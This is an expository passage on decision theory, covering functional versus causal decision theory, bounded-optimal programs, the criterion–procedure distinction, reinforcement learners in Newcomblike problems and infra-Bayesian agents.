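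A commenter on Schwarz's essay argued that the cases where FDT does badly are impossible, since a perfect predictor would never blackmail an agent that refuses. Schwarz answered that the predictors in his examples can make mistakes. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents. But he thinks a better test is how well agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them, and he expects CDT agents to do better on that test.

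### Avoiding the impossible supposition

Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* he thinks the problem of impossible suppositions is solvable. A particular mathematical function can't give a different output, but "whatever algorithm I use" could, because I might have used another algorithm. Most people don't know what algorithm they use, so the second supposition is the natural one for them. It still favours one-boxing, smoking and staying in Damascus. Schwarz had suggested something similar.

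But it may not do everything Yudkowsky and Soares want. They imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. If I had used a different algorithm, an alien who had no contact with my species would still have used the old one. To make the alien's choice vary with mine, I have to suppose the function itself gives a different output.

Kocurek also accepts that the impossible supposition may be the relevant one for an artificial agent that knows its own source code. In such cases, he suggests treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. Someone who supposes that a contradiction is true might, for example, be using "not" in a different sense. The theorist can still use "not" in the ordinary sense to describe the agent's probabilities, so they obey the usual rules. This answers Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities, but Kocurek admits that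 part of the problem remains, because the proposal doesn't specify which changes of meaning are reasonable for the agent.

Barnett tries to do without logical dependence. The agent evaluates the causal effects of having a policy, including how predictors and simulations respond to it. This requires an account of what a policy is and when it exists, because a policy can affect a forecast only if it exists before the forecast is made.

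### Where the matter stood in 2026

By 2024, philosophers had begun to treat FDT as a serious alternative, even when they didn't accept it. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this. They point out that FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also favour one-boxing there.

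No account of logical counterfactuals was generally accepted as of October 2026, and some recent work doesn't use one. The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues don't need to be given a graph of logical connections. Sjölander's 2026 comparison of decision theories uses ordinary causal models, which suffice when a predictor has examined the agent but not when two strangers happen to reason alike.

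*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the same recommendations as cooperation with one's past self. On this view, someone who pays in the counterfactual mugging is keeping a bargain they would have wanted to make before the coin toss. This makes paying easier to accept, though it is less clear how this framing applies to a copy that was never anyone's past self.

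Dai has become less confident that UDT is a solution. In 2023 he suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented FDT as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, instead of as a clear advance.

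## Limited machines: the best program and the policy that training reaches

An agent that checked every possible proof before acting would never act. Most of the theories compared so far avoid this problem by ranking acts or policies without counting the time the agent takes to find them. Suppose each second of thinking lowers an agent's utility by 1. A full analysis takes six seconds and finds an act with utility 10, for a net gain of 4. A quick rule takes one second and finds an act with utility 7, for a net gain of 6. The quick rule is therefore the better decision procedure, even though it picks the worse act.

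### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that designers of artificial agents should look for the best program, because programs are what designers control. Suppose a machine M can run any program in a set L, and will face one of a class of environments, where environment E has probability P(E). Let U(l, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens when M runs program *l* in E. The value of the program is

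V(l, M) = Σ_E P(E) · U(l, M, E)

and a program in L is bounded-optimal if no other program in L has a higher value. This is an ex ante value, like the value of a policy, except that it includes thinking time. If the program thinks for six seconds, U takes account of whatever goes wrong while the machine does nothing.

A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, has the best of all policies, even if no program could carry it out in time. In tournament chess, a personal computer running Shannon's full search would find the right move if it ran for long enough, but it would lose every game on time, so its actual policy is terrible. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, because it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began thinking.

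A bounded-optimal chess program must exist, at least for a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That memory holds about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is finite, though it has about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play legal chess, but at least one of those that do must have the highest expected score against a given population of opponents.

### Deciding how to decide

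A less drastic change is to keep evaluating one decision at a time but account for the time and effort spent deliberating. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian interpret this as finding, for each decision, the best combination of a sequence of computations and the act it leads to. They object that finding this combination also takes time, and can be harder than the original problem.

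To see the difficulty, suppose that the agent in the opening example sometimes faces an emergency. The full analysis then finds an act worth 20, while the quick rule still finds one worth 7. The agent can spend one extra second finding out whether it is in an emergency before it chooses a method. The average net gains are:

| Share of emergencies | Always quick | Always full analysis | Check, then choose | Best method each time, with free checking |
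|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.8 |

The last column shows what the agent would get if it used the best method for each decision without having to work out which method that is. None of the three programs achieves this. When emergencies are rare, checking for them isn't worthwhile.

Once the time spent on a check is counted, the next question is how long to spend deciding whether to check. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They can first decide how to analyse the question, before that how to choose a method of analysis, and so on. Adding each level seems as reasonable as adding the one before, but people don't face problems with infinitely many levels.

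Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by scoring the program as a whole. V already includes any time the program spends deciding how to think, so the machine doesn't have to justify its choice of method at a further level. In the first row of the table, the best of the three programs uses the quick rule without checking whether it should, because the time spent checking would, on average, lose more value than the check would gain.

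The designer still has to decide how long to spend looking for a good program. This is less of a problem if the program will make many decisions. In the second row, checking gains 0.6 per decision over always using the quick rule, so 10,000 decisions make up for a loss of 6,000 from the design effort. Someone who must act once, now, can't spread the design effort over many decisions.

### Sorting the mail

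For some simple machines, Russell and Subramanian prove which programs are best. Each machine has a collection of procedures with known running times and average quality. If a result loses a fixed amount of value per second, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest average quality after subtracting that loss, as in the opening example. If there is a known deadline, it runs only the highest-quality procedure that can finish by then.

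Running several procedures in sequence is useful when the deadline is unpredictable. Their example is a machine that reads addresses with neural networks and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. One network takes two seconds and is right 60% of the time, and another takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time. If neither has finished when the next letter arrives, the machine rejects the current letter and earns nothing.

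- The fast network alone finishes in time for 80% of letters and sorts 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of them correctly.
- The slow network alone finishes in time for 50% and sorts 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% correctly.
- If the machine runs the fast network and then the slow one, it uses the fast network's answer for 50% of letters and the slow network's for 30%. It sorts 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 57% correctly.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 networks to choose from. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network with the same computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. The simulation assumed a formula for how accuracy rises with running time, so the 7% may not hold in a real sorting office.

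They also allow for networks learned from examples, with only rough estimates of their quality. If each network is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the sequence built from them is at most 0.04 worse than the best possible sequence.

### Allowing for a faster machine

The strict definition is fragile, because a slightly different machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore borrow an idea from the theory of algorithms, where researchers usually ignore constant factors in running time. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

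V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n) for every program l′

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V\* is a program's lowest value across environments of complexity n. The program *l* can match every rival's worst case if it runs on a faster machine.

This looser standard lets them construct a program for deadlines that nobody knows in advance. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best one for two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on. If it must answer after five seconds on a machine four times as fast, it has already finished the eight-second program, because 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds of computing takes only 3.75. So it does at least as well as a program designed for a five-second deadline on the original machine. The same speedup is enough for other deadlines. If there is no deadline but delay makes an answer less valuable, someone also has to specify how good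 an answer must be before the program stops.

A factor of four might be acceptable, but the definition allows any constant k. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous.

### What the definition leaves to the designer

Bounded optimality depends on which environments the designer chooses and how probable each one is. In the table above, raising the share of emergencies from 10% to 60% changes the best program from always quick to always thorough. A program can be optimal for the whole class of environments and disastrous in one the designer thought improbable or left out. AIXI has a similar problem because it depends on its prior, though a designer with records from a sorting office has a better basis for choosing probabilities than someone choosing a prior for the whole universe.

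Finding the best program can also be hopeless. Russell and Subramanian say they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, and checking every candidate is impossible. Their definition guarantees that the best program could run on the machine, but not that anyone could find it. Shannon's full search, by contrast, is easy to write down but impossible to run.

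They suspect, without proof, that designs meant for unlimited computing power may be poor starting points for limited machines. This conflicts with the case for defining an unbounded ideal first. Chess partly supports both views, because programmers kept the game tree but got much of their programs' strength from estimates and search methods that weren't part of the ideal.

The environments in their definition respond only to the machine's acts, so they don't include a predictor who reads the program. A designer could include one by letting U depend on the program itself. The best program would then refuse counterfactual blackmail, for the same reasons as before.

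Limits on a machine can also change how others respond to it. When two unlimited players play a known number of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is to defect every time, because both reason backward from the last round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium for players with limited memory. In the simplest case, a player can't count the rounds, so it can't wait until the last round to defect.

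### Right acts and good ways of deciding

Moral philosophers had already separated what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics objected that nobody has time to work out the consequences of every act. In 1971 Eugene Bales replied that a theory's criterion of right acts need not be the procedure people use to decide. A paramedic who follows a checklist may save more lives than one who stops to calculate, and a utilitarian can recommend the checklist while admitting that it sometimes leads to the wrong treatment.

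R. M. Hare made a similar distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel who thinks instantly and without bias, and so can work out the best act in every case. People think more slowly and tend to make exceptions in their own favour, so they should usually follow simple principles. They can choose these principles by thinking more like the archangel when they have time.

Peter Railton extended the point to character in 1984. In his example, Juan travels to comfort his wife when donating the fare to famine relief might do more good. Juan's devotion may still be part of the best character he could have, since people who calculated before every act of love would probably do less good overall. Railton still judges the act by the utilitarian standard, so the visit can be wrong even though it comes from a character Juan has good reason to keep.

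Thorstad examines the same gap for ordinary choices. Someone booking a hotel for a conference decides to take the first room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. The rule saves effort and usually works well, but here it makes her reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one for almost $150. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when thinking takes more effort than it is worth.

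One way to avoid this paradox is to call an act rational whenever a rational way of deciding produced it. Thorstad attributes this view to Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of limited decision-makers, and it closely resembles the step in Gauthier's argument that makes drinking the toxin rational. Thorstad objects that this view hides mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. It may be sensible not to check every quick answer, since checking takes effort, but that doesn't make 10 cents a sensible answer.

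Thorstad would evaluate the act, the way of deciding and the choice of a way of deciding separately, each by whether it was the best option of its kind. On this view, the hotel guest chose a good rule but a bad room. Thorstad can also answer the regress this way. A person can face problems at several levels, each with its own solution, and at very high levels the best solution is not to think about the problem at all. *Resource-rational analysis*, a research programme in cognitive science, likewise treats many apparent mistakes as results of using limited mental resources well.

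Judging her rule and her act separately works well for the hotel guest because she doesn't know about her mistake. If she learned of the better room before paying, she could book it and keep her rule for future trips. The trading program facing blackmail has no such option, because being ready to pay invites the threat. So the distinction between a criterion and a procedure explains why limited agents need rules, but doesn't settle whether an agent should follow its policy when it can see that another act is better.

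### What a learning agent settles on

A designer who can't find the best program can train a program instead. In value-based reinforcement learning, an agent tries different acts, receives rewards and keeps an estimate of the reward each act leads to. It increasingly chooses the acts with the highest estimates. This method works well in many environments that respond only to the agent's acts.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that also respond to the agent's policy. It gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested by driving carefully on some days and more aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. The test might show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify longer journeys. But once many such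 cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, some drivers will cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one from which no single departure would increase expected reward. They assume that the agent eventually chooses the acts with the highest estimates almost all the time, and that its estimates would become accurate if its policy settled down. The usual learning rules meet the second condition if the agent keeps trying every act and the environment responds smoothly to changes in its policy. Under these assumptions, if the agent settled on a policy while another act had a higher expected reward, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would start choosing the other act.

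Newcomb's problem shows what this can cost. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor samples its policy by running a separate copy once. The opaque box is then full with probability p whichever act the agent itself goes on to choose. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The policy as a whole is worth

p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p)(1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000p

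| Probability of one-boxing | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In every row, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so accurate estimates always favour it. As the agent takes both boxes more often, the box is full less often and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing remains higher. The agent's estimates may lag behind its policy, so it may swing back towards one-boxing for a while. But the only policy it can settle on is taking both boxes every time, the worst policy in the table.

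The outcome depends on the agent continuing to experiment. If it always takes one box, it never discovers the extra $1,000 and can keep winning the million. Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent must still meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it continues to take have equal value. A policy of always taking the same act meets this condition automatically.

What the agent learns also depends on what the predictor predicts. In most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy. If it is usually right, an agent that experiments earns far more on average when it takes one box, so it learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only the policy is more realistic for artificial agents. Such an agent can randomise, and someone with its source code may know its probabilities without knowing which act it will draw.

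### Policies that learners never reach

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In a version of the Damascus story, the man scores 10 if he avoids Death, and if he meets Death he scores 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. Death again samples his policy to choose a city. If he goes to Aleppo with probability *a*, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a and Damascus is worth 10a. The two are equal when *a* is 2/3, and this value also gives the best policy. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, agents that chose acts with probabilities based on their estimates reliably learned this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. An agent that almost always takes the act with the highest estimate can't settle on it, because it never mixes the two acts in those proportions.

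Sometimes a best policy exists, but the learner may never settle on any policy. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the agent. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Its best policy is to play the same move every time, since every game is then a draw. But if it always plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper would win, so the agent learns to play paper. The opponent then also plays paper, and scissors would win. Mixing the three moves equally is ratifiable, but it averages −3 per game.

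In the simulations, the agents kept switching between moves, though at least one kind switched less and less often. Bell and colleagues suspect that these agents never settle on a policy, but they haven't proved it. They do prove that agents fail to settle in another problem, which has three acts and only one ratifiable policy. When an agent is close to that policy, learning tends to move it further away.

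They leave open the behavior of policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly. In Newcomb's problem, the simplest of these methods has the same bias as value-based learning. It raises the probability of whichever act earns more under the current policy, without accounting for how that change affects what is in the box.

An agent could avoid this by learning the value of policies. If it took one box 90% of the time for a long period, and then 50% of the time for another, it would average about $900,100 in the first period and $500,500 in the second. It could then conclude that it should take one box more often. Bell and colleagues mention research on predicting a policy's value directly, but say it is not yet clear how practical this is. One obstacle is that there are usually far more policies than acts to learn about.

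### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, evaluates whole policies and allows for Knightian uncertainty, which the agent can't express as probabilities. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, calculates each policy's expected value under each one, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest.

In Grünwald and Halpern's example, where Y is 1 with probability 2/3, an agent's best policy was to always predict 1, but it abandoned that policy whichever value of X it saw. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by still counting the losses its policy would have had after the observations it didn't make. If it sees X = 0 and continues to predict 1, its worst-case loss over both values of X is still 1/3. If it switches to a coin toss, its worst-case loss rises to 2/3, which it would face if X were 0 exactly when Y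 was 1, so it continues to predict 1.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version of such an agent. They first checked that it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when its set contains only one hypothesis.

They then gave the infra-Bayesian agent two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Someone may change the probabilities at every step, perhaps to trick the agent. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first machine keeps paying more, since someone could be setting the probabilities to lure it into switching. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, but if it treats all the allowed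 probabilities as equally likely, it also plays the second machine.

In another experiment, one machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues compared its regret, measured against the best policy for the actual world, with that of a Bayesian agent that takes the act with the highest expected value:

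| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior, because it keeps playing the worse machine to avoid a danger that usually isn't there. A designer who has good evidence about the risks should therefore use that evidence, while one who has none may accept the higher regret in exchange for protection against a badly wrong prior.

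Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor has accuracy α. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so a policy is worth

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Increasing p raises this value when 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, which happens when α is above 0.55. The agent did take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, and took both when it was lower.

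This result comes from scoring whole policies, and any agent that maximised the formula would do the same. There is only one hypothesis, so the worst case plays no part. The agent also knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues have so far built agents only for problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, and those agents' regret grows in proportion to how long they play. In Newcomb's problem, a learning agent would still have to work out from its rewards that the predictor was responding to its policy.
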